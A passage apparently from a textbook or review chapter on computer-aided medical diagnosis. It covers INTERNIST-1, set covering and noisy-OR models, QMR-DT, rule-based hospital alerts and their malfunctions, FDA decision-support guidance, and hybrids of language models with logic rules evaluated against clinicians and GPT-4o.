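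Its most common error, made six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and treated the patient's low potassium as a result. Low potassium can help bring on the disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. The disease profile listed causes and effects without distinguishing them. The program also did not account for time, and it counted closely related findings twice, such as raised bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

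### The fewest diseases that cover the findings

INTERNIST-1's points came from judgment, and its developers called the scoring ad hoc. Other researchers looked for an exact definition of what the program was trying to find. Reggia, Nau and Wang (1983), in *A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems*, based theirs on set covering, a standard problem in mathematics. In the version that Peng and Reggia (1986) use in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, a diagnostic problem has four parts:

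- D, a set of diseases
- M, a set of possible findings
- C, a list of which diseases can cause which findings
- M⁺, the findings that this patient has.

A set of diseases covers M⁺ if every finding in M⁺ has at least one possible cause in the set. The simplest criterion is to choose the covering set with the fewest diseases. This method compares whole combinations of diseases, whereas INTERNIST-1 settled on one disease at a time.

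The following table, with invented figures, is enough to try it. The second column gives the share of patients who have each disease, and the columns after it give the probability that the disease causes each finding.

| Disease | Patients who have it | Cough | Joint pain | Enlarged lymph nodes in the chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 5% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Osteoarthritis | 10% | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
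| Sarcoidosis | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose a patient has a cough and joint pain. Set covering considers only whether each entry in the table is zero. Bronchitis and osteoarthritis together cover both findings, but sarcoidosis covers both by itself, so set covering chooses sarcoidosis.

### The most probable diseases

The noisy-OR model uses the probabilities as well. It assumes that each disease the patient has gets an independent chance to cause a finding, and that the finding is absent only if all of them fail to cause it. If qᵢ is the probability that disease i causes the finding, then

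P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ),

where the product runs over the diseases present. A patient with both bronchitis and sarcoidosis, for example, has a cough with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. The name comes from logic. If every qᵢ were 1, the finding would be present whenever the first disease or the second or any other was.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probabilities, as in the car example, but a combination of diseases no longer guarantees the findings, so its prior probability has to be multiplied by the probability that it produces both. Assuming that the diseases occur independently:

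| Diseases present | Prior probability | Probability of both findings | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis and osteoarthritis | 0.0050 | 0.64 | 0.00320 | **92%** |
| Sarcoidosis only | 0.00086 | 0.25 | 0.00021 | 6% |
| Sarcoidosis with one or both of the others | 0.00015 | 0.45–0.81 | 0.00007 | 2% |

The two methods disagree. The patient probably has two common diseases, so the smallest explanation isn't the most probable one, as with the car's blown fuse.

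If a chest X-ray shows no enlarged lymph nodes, the probability of sarcoidosis falls from 8% to less than 1%, but basic set covering still gives sarcoidosis because it considers only the findings that are present. If the X-ray does show enlarged nodes, only sarcoidosis can explain them, and both methods choose sarcoidosis alone.

Choosing the explanation with the fewest diseases works better when all the diseases are about equally rare, because each extra disease then makes a combination much less probable. Peng and Reggia worked out when each of several criteria for simplicity is appropriate. One looser criterion keeps every set that contains no unnecessary disease. In the example, it would keep both sarcoidosis and the pair of common diseases, and the doctor would choose between them.

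### QMR-DT

In 1985 an extended version of INTERNIST-1's knowledge base went into a successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), according to *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991). QMR-DT, a research project, turned this knowledge base into a noisy-OR network with about 600 diseases, 4,000 findings and 40,000 links between them. In *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1990) took the probabilities from QMR's disease profiles and from national statistics on hospital discharges. Each finding also has a small "leak" probability of occurring without any of the listed diseases, so the network doesn't have to attribute every finding to one of them.

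Exact calculation is slow for patients with many present findings. Absent findings are easy to handle because the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease. The probability that a finding is present is 1 minus such a product, and multiplying out m of these expressions gives 2ᵐ terms. Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, found a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of diseases and of absent findings, but still doubles with each present finding. Ten present findings give about a thousand terms, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Shwe and colleagues instead estimated the answer by random simulation.

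The network is easier to audit than certainty factors because a 0.8 for bronchitis and cough has a definite meaning, which a hospital could compare with its own records. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that networks of this general kind overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped create for MYCIN. But many of QMR-DT's numbers were translated from expert judgments on a five-point scale. Hospital statistics also overstate how common serious diseases are among people who visit a family doctor. The network treats diseases as independent, so it leaves out INTERNIST-1's roughly 2,600 links between diseases that cause or accompany one another.

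### Four commercial programs

By the early 1990s, doctors could buy several diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered each case using the vocabulary each program's developer supplied. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, as did the experts.

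None of the programs was best on every measure. They listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses in an average list were relevant, and the lists included fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but agreed were relevant.

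*Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis*, an earlier evaluation of Meditel, found that the program listed the correct diagnosis in 80% to 90% of cases. Berner and colleagues chose hard cases, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a score depends on the choice of patients. The programs were most useful as a source of ideas for someone who could recognise the good ones. They carried out the generation stage of abduction, but the doctor still had to do most of the selection. DXplain outlasted most of its rivals, and researchers tested it against language models in 2025.

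### Why few doctors used them

Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, and the later programs were used only occasionally. Inaccuracy was only part of the reason, since MYCIN had performed as well as specialists.

Entering the findings took a lot of work. In a consultation that Miller and colleagues print, the user typed in 50 findings the patient had and 15 the patient lacked, all in INTERNIST-1's special vocabulary, before the program asked its first question. MYCIN asked for facts one at a time, and in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* it was still collecting symptoms and dates at question 16. Most of this information was already in the patient's notes, but the programs couldn't read them. Shortliffe also found that doctors were annoyed if MYCIN didn't ask the basic questions first, so he changed the program to ask them first.

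Building the knowledge bases also took a lot of work, and they were never finished. INTERNIST-1's had taken 15 person-years by 1982 and still lacked more than a quarter of the major diagnoses. Some of MYCIN's knowledge was specific to Stanford's hospital, such as how often bacteria there resisted each drug, and another hospital would have had to substitute its own figures. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN project, warned colleagues that experts on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's certainty factors. She also doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. Yu and colleagues credited part of MYCIN's success to frequent updates, which somebody would have had to keep making.

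MYCIN also covered only blood infections and meningitis, so a doctor had to suspect one of these before consulting it. INTERNIST-1 and QMR were much broader, but doctors can diagnose most patients unaided and can't always tell which ones need a second opinion. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis therefore has no reason to spend half an hour using the program.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, and Fred Masarie criticised the idea that a doctor should hand over a patient's data and wait passively for a program's answer. The doctor has examined the patient and knows things that the program's vocabulary doesn't cover, so Miller and Masarie wanted the doctor to direct the diagnosis and the program to help with particular steps. QMR already worked partly in this way. Doctors could use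 it as a full consultant, but they could also look up a disease as in a textbook, or explore a few findings without entering the whole case.

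## Rule-based alerts and guidelines in hospitals

Simpler rules than those of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 did reach routine care once hospitals kept their records on computers. An alert inside an electronic health record can use the prescriptions and test results already stored there, so nobody has to type in the patient's findings. Fewer than 10% of US hospitals had electronic records in 2008, but 75% had at least a basic system by 2015 (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*).

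Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, diagnoses or recommendations. Most of what hospitals use doesn't attempt a diagnosis. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's computer systems. Of these, 28 reported having drug interaction alerts, 27 allergy alerts, and 21 reminders for screening and other preventive care.

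### A rule for amiodarone

Such an alert is usually an event-condition-action rule. Something happens in the record, the program checks some conditions, and if they hold it displays a recommendation. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule for amiodarone, a heart drug that often makes the thyroid underactive:

- Event: someone opens or changes the patient's record.
- Conditions: the patient has been on amiodarone for at least a year and has had no thyroid test in the past year.
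- Action: suggest ordering the test.

The reasoning is a single deduction, which a doctor can compare with the record in a few seconds.

Arden Syntax is a standard language for sharing rules like this between hospitals. A simplified version of the amiodarone rule would look like this, with TSH as the name of the thyroid test:

```
data:
  record_opened := event {record opened or changed};
  amio_start := read last {start date of current drug, code 40};
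  last_tsh := read last {TSH result};;
evoke:
  record_opened;;
logic:
  if amio_start is before 1 year ago
     and (last_tsh is null or time of last_tsh is before 1 year ago)
  then conclude true;
  endif;;
action:
  write "Consider ordering a TSH test.";;
```

The standard covers everything except the text in curly braces, so a hospital that borrows the rule can reuse its medical logic but must replace that text with queries to its own database.

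Clinical Quality Language, a newer standard, instead makes these links through named "value sets", such as "amiodarone products". A rule refers to the set by name, and the list of codes in it is kept outside the rule. When a product gets a new code, someone can update the list once, and the change applies to every rule that uses it. The language expresses only the conditions, and other standards supply the event and the action. Hospitals can also use these conditions to count the patients who are overdue for a test.

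### How much the alerts change care

Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 controlled trials of on-screen tools that prompt doctors to follow a recommendation. The trials included about 1.2 million patients. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. The tools raised that share by an average of 5.8 percentage points, so more than half of patients still did not receive it. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation between trials. They acknowledge that averaging such different results is normally unwise.

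Effects on health were smaller, with a median improvement of 0.3 points in the 30 trials that reported outcomes such as reaching a blood pressure target or avoiding a blood clot. Barry, a professor of medicine, summarizes an earlier meta-analysis of 16 trials with more than 37,000 patients, which found no overall effect on deaths. About 6% of patients died in each group. A reminder can help only if the doctor would otherwise have forgotten, acts on it, and finds something treatable, so these results don't show that the recommendations were wrong.

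Hatton, Quarton and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing*, reviewed 15 studies of hospital software that helps doctors choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism, as MYCIN was designed to do. Most of the programs used rules based on guidelines and existing medical knowledge. The odds that a prescription followed the guidelines were 75% higher with the software. The odds of death were 24% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to 1% higher, and most of the studies were not randomized. The evidence was strongest for reduced use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, whose overuse encourages resistance.

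### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies that Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006).

An override may be the right decision. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A high override rate can therefore mean that a rule is too broad or that clinicians are ignoring good advice, and someone has to read the patients' records to find out which.

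Frequent irrelevant alerts can also lead clinicians to dismiss useful ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Only 17 of the 122 trials in Kwan and colleagues' analysis took it into account. Gains were 4.8 points larger for systems that required a reason for rejecting the advice, though this estimate is imprecise, and 4.4 points larger for systems that let the doctor carry out the recommendation from the alert itself. These figures compare different trials, so other differences between the trials may be responsible.

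### When the rules stop working

In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the Boston hospital's software and chose the amiodarone rule as an example. The alert did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The software's internal code for amiodarone had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but nobody had updated the rule. The team fixed the rule the next day.

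Wright and colleagues then looked for similar problems and described four malfunctions. They estimated the missing or extra alerts by projecting how often each rule would normally have fired, allowing for long-term trends and for quieter weekends:

| Rule | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
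| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | A separate drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

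The two conditions added to the lead rule checked the child's sex and smoking status. Whoever added them had not specified which values should match, so both were always false and the rule could never fire. Staff were supposed to record every change in a database, but it had no entry for the rule since 2006, and a bug had damaged the automatic log. The team had to restore old backups from tape to find out what had happened.

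The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test after a software upgrade that was supposed to tidy up the code without changing what it did.

Other hospitals have similar problems. Of the 29 officers in the survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Eighteen blamed software upgrades, and the same number blamed changes to codes or data fields. The survey was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found the same patterns across organizations and record systems.

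### Why nobody noticed

The logic of the amiodarone rule was correct throughout, but one of its symbols, "40", no longer referred to the drug in new prescriptions. A doctor who read the rule in plain English would have found nothing wrong, and one who read the code would have needed to know the current drug codes to notice the fault.

The number of alerts also fell gradually. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so none of their alerts were missing at first. Over the whole period, the rule still fired 23,519 times, about 70% of the expected number. Doctors who saw the alert for some patients had little reason to suspect that it was missing for others.

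Missing alerts are harder to audit than wrong ones because they leave no derivation to examine. The antiplatelet rule produced wrong alerts. It recommends drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who aren't already taking one. When the classification service reported that no drugs belonged to the antiplatelet group, the program treated every patient as not taking one and displayed the alert for everyone with the disease. Users complained almost immediately, but finding the cause took several weeks. The lamp program had a similar weakness, since it answered "no" when nobody had entered the position of a switch.

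The same kind of coding error can therefore suppress alerts or trigger too many, depending on whether the rule requires something to be present or absent. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving the route by which patients take a drug, with examples of both false and missing alerts. A common cause was a list that wrongly included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body, so that a rule could treat a skin cream like a tablet.

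### Tests that catch the failures

The usual way to discover a malfunction was a complaint. In the survey, 24 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from ongoing testing and six from reports on how the alerts were performing. Complaints work well for extra alerts but poorly for missing ones, so hospitals need other checks:

- After any change to the rules or a major upgrade, staff can run test patients through all the rules, including those they didn't mean to change. A two-year-old with no lead test would have exposed the accidental edit.
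- Before changing a code, they can search for every rule that uses it. This would have caught the amiodarone problem before it affected anyone.
- They can track how often each alert fires and investigate unexpected changes. Wright and colleagues found the lead problem by plotting graphs for all 201 active alerts.
- They can monitor outside services separately, since a correct rule can fail when its source of data does.

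Each check can miss broken rules. A test patient created before November 2009 might have kept code 40 and passed the test, so test records need current codes. A sudden drop is easier to see on a graph than a slow decline, and a graph can't show that a rule has never worked, because its alert rate has always been zero. Wright and colleagues also recommend that someone other than the rule's writer test it.

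### Using AI to update the rules

Language models could help keep rules up to date as guidelines change, but there is little published evidence on how well they do this. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026) reports that AI reliably updated decision pathways for cancer pain, fatigue and depression and matched the experts' recommendations. Its errors were omissions, not unsafe advice.

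Omissions are less alarming than a dangerous dose, but they can be harder to find. If an updated pathway leaves out a group of patients, the software will give no recommendation for them, just as the amiodarone rule gave none for new patients. An expert reviewing the update should therefore check the advice it contains and also compare it line by line with the guideline. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence that a rule will work in a particular hospital. A model given only the text of the amiodarone rule could confirm that yearly thyroid tests are sensible, but it would need the drug dictionary to detect that the code was out of date.

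Some new products answer clinicians' questions instead of sending alerts. Vaidya and Hughes (2026) report in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that Mayo Clinic Platform launched a chatbot in November 2026 that clinicians can ask about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties. A clinician who has forgotten about the thyroid test may not think to ask about it, so such a tool can't fully replace alerts.

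### The US test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and it must support the decisions of health professionals, not patients. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

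FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the law and makes nonbinding recommendations. To meet the fourth criterion, a developer should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. For the amiodarone rule, this would include the treatment start date, the date of the last thyroid test and the guideline behind the advice.

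The FDA gives many examples, including these:

| Software | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate and the other criteria are met |
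| Predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |

The last two are devices partly because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert told them to act.

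Software based on machine learning can also meet the criterion, and a description of its methods, data and test results may be enough to explain its general approach. Such a description gives a clinician less to check than a derivation that shows every step. The criterion concerns the recommendations that software presents, so it offers little protection against an alert that never appears. The amiodarone rule failed for more than three years even though its logic was easy to review.

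### Do clinicians review the basis?

The legal test is whether the software is intended to let clinicians examine the reasons for a recommendation, regardless of whether they do so. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but there is little direct evidence on how often clinicians examine those reasons in practice.

Researchers have more often measured whether clinicians use the software at all, though this is still uncommon. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used it 34.2% of the time, but only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported a figure. Use was higher when developers had formally evaluated whether the necessary patient data were available and good enough. A clinician can accept or dismiss an alert without reading the explanation, so neither use nor overriding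 shows that the clinician reviewed the advice. Requiring a reason for rejecting advice doesn't solve this, because clinicians who accept the advice don't have to give one.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that showing clinicians the basis for a system's answer helps them catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the improvement over predictions alone could have been due to chance. Clinicians might do better with a simple rule, because a treatment date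 and a missing test are much easier to check than a highlighted X-ray, but they would still have to check them.

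## Language models combined with medical rules

Early diagnosis programs needed experts to write their rules and doctors to type in each patient's findings. Language models can do much of both jobs, and can also infer facts that a patient's record leaves out. In most systems that combine language models with medical rules, as in the translator-and-solver systems, the main risk is an error in the formal statements from which a program draws the conclusion.

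### A rule base written by a language model

In McCoy, a language model writes the rules. Gemou and Lamprou (2025), in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, describe the system, which they first entered in a student research competition in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives a medical text about a disease, with a template for the rules.
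2. It writes rules of the form "the diagnosis is pneumonia if the patient has symptoms x and y". It also writes rules for diseases with overlapping symptoms, and links from one symptom to another.
3. A program adds the patient's symptoms and test results.
4. An answer set solver looks for a diagnosis. It may assume symptoms that nobody recorded, but it prefers to assume as few as possible.

McCoy assumes symptoms so that the rule for some disease will apply, whereas the program in the car example assumed faults that would explain the symptoms. A constraint also forces McCoy to return at least one diagnosis, so it would return one even for a healthy patient.

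Gemou and Lamprou tested McCoy on a public dataset of symptoms and diagnoses. McCoy correctly diagnosed 95% of chickenpox cases and all cases of pneumonia and the common cold. They did not compare it with another system, test it with some symptoms removed, or report how often it gave these diagnoses to patients with other diseases. The test also covered just three diseases, compared with INTERNIST-1's 500, so it shows only that a language model can write a small set of working rules.

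McCoy prints an explanation tree for each diagnosis. In one tree, a diagnosis of chickenpox rests partly on "high fever". The solver derived this from "mild fever", which it had derived from "loss of appetite". A doctor who follows the branches can see and reject this reasoning, but one who reads only the top level may mistake the high fever for a measured finding.

### Rules with degrees of truth

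Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, use a language model to read the patient's notes as well. They illustrate their system with a 58-year-old smoker who has had a heavy feeling in his chest for ten days, usually after climbing stairs:

1. The language model turns the notes into separate facts, such as chest pain on exertion and a normal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.
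2. A second pass compares each fact with the notes and removes any that they don't support.
3. Each symptom receives a weight between 0 and 1, based on the wording of the notes and on similar past cases. The chest pain gets 0.8.
4. Rules combine the weighted facts to score each disease, and the system adjusts the scores for how common each disease is. The result is 0.72 for stable angina, 0.18 for chest pain unrelated to the heart and 0.10 for a heart attack.
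5. A logic program derives the diagnosis from the same facts and rules, and the system prints an explanation.

A cardiologist who thinks the pain is atypical can lower its weight. The score for angina then falls to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of immediate angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries).

The final scores come from the formula

P(disease) = ρπ / Σρπ,

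where π is the prevalence of the disease among people of the patient's age, sex and region, and ρ is the highest value that any rule gives the disease. This looks like Bayes' rule, but ρ measures how well a rule's conditions hold, not how probable the findings are if the patient has the disease. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean a 72% chance of angina. MYCIN's certainty factors invited the same misreading.

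Physicians can add exceptions to the rules, change weights or supply counterexamples, and the system saves every version so that they can see why a diagnosis changed. It also adjusts weights by itself after a mistake. Suppose a patient has four symptoms whose weights add up to 1.5 for the true disease and 1.9 for a wrong one, and the true disease is supposed to lead by 0.4. To make up the shortfall of 0.8, the system adds 0.1 to each of the four weights for the true disease and subtracts 0.1 from each of the four for the wrong one. It has then changed eight weights because of one patient, and some of them may have been right. The log contains the changes but no medical reason for them.

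Fan and colleagues compared the system with GPT-4o on three datasets. The table gives the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct:

| Cases | Full system | Rules only | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short symptom descriptions | **44.8%** | 37.4% | 39.0% |
| Online consultations | 42.0% | 32.6% | **48.6%** |
| Online consultations, unsuitable cases removed | 47.0% | not tested | **49.9%** |
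| Hospital records | **57.2%** | not tested | 53.3% |

Two other language models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than GPT-4o. In the hospital cases, the system's first diagnoses covered 45.6% of the diseases on record, compared with 42.0% for GPT-4o. These figures measure sensitivity, and the study does not report specificity.

Rules with weights and prevalence clearly did better than plain rules, but the results against GPT-4o are mixed. Some of the unsuitable cases had a diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base, and a clinic can't exclude such patients.

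Fan and colleagues did not test the system by removing evidence, but their printed angina rule suggests a problem. The rule requires that the program find no *elevated* troponin result, so the program would still return stable angina if someone deleted the normal result from the record or if nobody had done the test.

A language model writes the readable proof tree, so a clinician should check it against the logic program's own run. GPT-4o found errors in about 1% of the extracted symptoms and scored the explanations between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 4. This is weak evidence because the system also relies on GPT-4o to extract the symptoms.

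### Inferring what a record leaves out

Patients can join a clinical trial only if they meet its criteria, such as an age limit or a minimum blood count. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes αNeSy-CTM, a system built to check whether a patient qualifies, using a description of the patient and the text of the trial.

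Suppose a trial requires an ECOG status of at least 3. Doctors use this scale to describe how well a patient manages daily life, from 0 for fully active upwards, and a patient at 3 spends more than half of the day in a bed or chair. The description gives no status, but it mentions that a 63-year-old man walks independently and can shop for groceries. The system proceeds as follows:

1. The language model infers that his status is 0 or 1, which would explain what he can do.
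2. It writes the trial's criteria, the recorded facts and the inferred fact as formulas.
3. A solver called Z3 looks for values that satisfy all the formulas. It finds none, because the status can't be both at most 1 and at least 3, so the answer is "ineligible".

The system also has a repair loop for coding errors, like Logic-LM's.

Without the inferred status, the solver could choose any value, including 3, and the answer would be "eligible". The design counts missing information in the patient's favour. For a given set of criteria, adding inferred facts can only make the system stricter, because a new formula can create a contradiction but never remove one.

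Some of what Qu and colleagues call abduction is closer to translation, such as turning "the patient is an adult" into "age ≥ 18", which doesn't involve guessing at an explanation.

They tested the system on 600 pairs of patients and trials from a public benchmark, half of them eligible. Every method used the same three language models. The table gives their average sensitivity, the share of eligible patients accepted, followed by specificity, the share of ineligible patients rejected:

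| Method | 2021 cases | 2022 cases | 2023 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87%, 42% | 89%, 41% | 91%, 25% |
| Written reasoning | 80%, 53% | 82%, 56% | 82%, 38% |
| Formulas, but no solver | 75%, 53% | 70%, 61% | 88%, 46% |
| Formulas and solver | 60%, 81% | 59%, 86% | 79%, 69% |
| αNeSy-CTM (inferred facts as well) | 56%, 82% | 57%, 90% | 76%, 76% |

The solver made the largest difference. Inferred facts raised specificity and lowered sensitivity in every year, as expected from the logic. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.4% without them to 72.8% with them, although a breakdown in the paper's appendix gives 70.4% and 72.1%.

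The value of this trade depends on how many patients are eligible. Using the 2023 figures, Qu and colleagues work through a case in which 50 of 1,000 patients are eligible. Direct answers would list about 762 patients for staff to review, of whom 46 would be eligible. αNeSy-CTM would list 268, of whom 38 would be eligible. Staff would have much less to read, but eight more eligible patients would not hear about the trial. On the 2021 and 2022 cases, αNeSy-CTM missed more than 40% of eligible patients.

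### What happens when evidence is missing

Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing evidence. They took 100 cases that the system had classified correctly both with and without inferred facts, and had GPT-3.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit hid direct mentions of a relevant fact but left weaker clues, and the other weakened the link between a fact and the criterion it bears on. They told GPT-3.5 to leave the correct answer unchanged.

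On the edited cases, the system was 98.0% accurate with inferred facts and 91.5% accurate without them. It wrongly accepted two patients with inferred facts and 15 without them, and wrongly rejected two in both versions. Abduction helped the system use indirect clues, at least on cases that were easy for it before the edits.

The test leaves out the harder cases, where the deciding fact is missing and the right answer is that eligibility can't be determined yet. αNeSy-CTM can't give that answer. In one failure, it returned "ineligible" because it had run out of attempts to correct its own code. A second solver search, like the one in the refund example, would separate patients who meet the criteria from patients whose records merely don't rule them out.

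*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, describes a system that combines a language model with a rule engine and classifies patients as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, it emails the investigator to ask for the missing information, extracts the facts from the reply and runs the rules again. Its developers tested it on synthetic cases.

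### Prescreening for real cancer trials

Hospitals have begun to try hybrids for prescreening, in which staff search records for patients who may qualify for a trial. In October 2026, So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania presented a prospective study of a neuro-symbolic workflow for a national phase III trial in prostate cancer. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) reports that the workflow improved efficiency and made the group of patients considered eligible more diverse, but the article's summary gives no figures.

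BiotechHunter's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction* reproduces a registry entry that appears to describe the same study. According to the entry, software from the company Mendel extracts the trial's criteria from the records of about 300 patients and ranks the patients by how many criteria they meet. In Syfrah's copy of the entry, the comparison is with historical controls. Such a comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the clinic.

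A randomized trial from 2026 gives firmer evidence. Parikh, Kolla and Beothy asked trained staff to review the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, alone or with a neuro-symbolic language model. Accuracy was 76.5% with the model and 71.1% without it, but a review took about 37 minutes either way. Automation bias limited the results in some areas. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the model alone was less accurate than the staff. It also discloses that Mendel funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

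CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* discusses a larger study, in which another neuro-symbolic system screened 3,804 patients with advanced cancer over 12 months. The system combines language models with a graph of medical knowledge about cancer, and people review its output.

### A readable tree for fainting

Syncope, or fainting, can be harmless or a sign of dangerous heart disease. In a study of 266 patients from three hospitals (Furlan, 2026), language models helped prepare the training data, and a decision tree made the predictions. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, so a doctor can follow the path that led to a prediction.

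Two experienced investigators had independently decided from the medical reports whether each patient's syncope was cardiovascular. The researchers scored the trees with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The trees scored 0.57 for the cause of the syncope and 0.43 for adverse events within 30 days.

An earlier model also reached 0.43 for 30-day events. Clinical rules raised its score from 0.32, according to *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*. However, the researchers searched the complete dataset for useful rules, so the rules may fit those patients better than new ones. In *Validation of syncope short-term outcomes prediction by machine learning models*, the best model scored 0.32 on 257 patients at an Italian hospital. The patients differed between studies, so the scores can't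 be used to rank the models, but there is no sign in them that using a readable tree reduced accuracy much.

### DXplain against general language models

DXplain, one of the four commercial programs from the 1990s comparison, now covers more than 2,680 diseases. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared it with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers work at the laboratory that developed DXplain. As far as they knew, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses:

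| Correct diagnosis listed | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | **56%** | 42% | 39% |
| With laboratory results | **72%** | 64% | 58% |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | **39%** | 36% | 22% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain also had help from three doctors, who marked the findings in each case, and two researchers, who translated the findings into the program's vocabulary. The language models read the original text.

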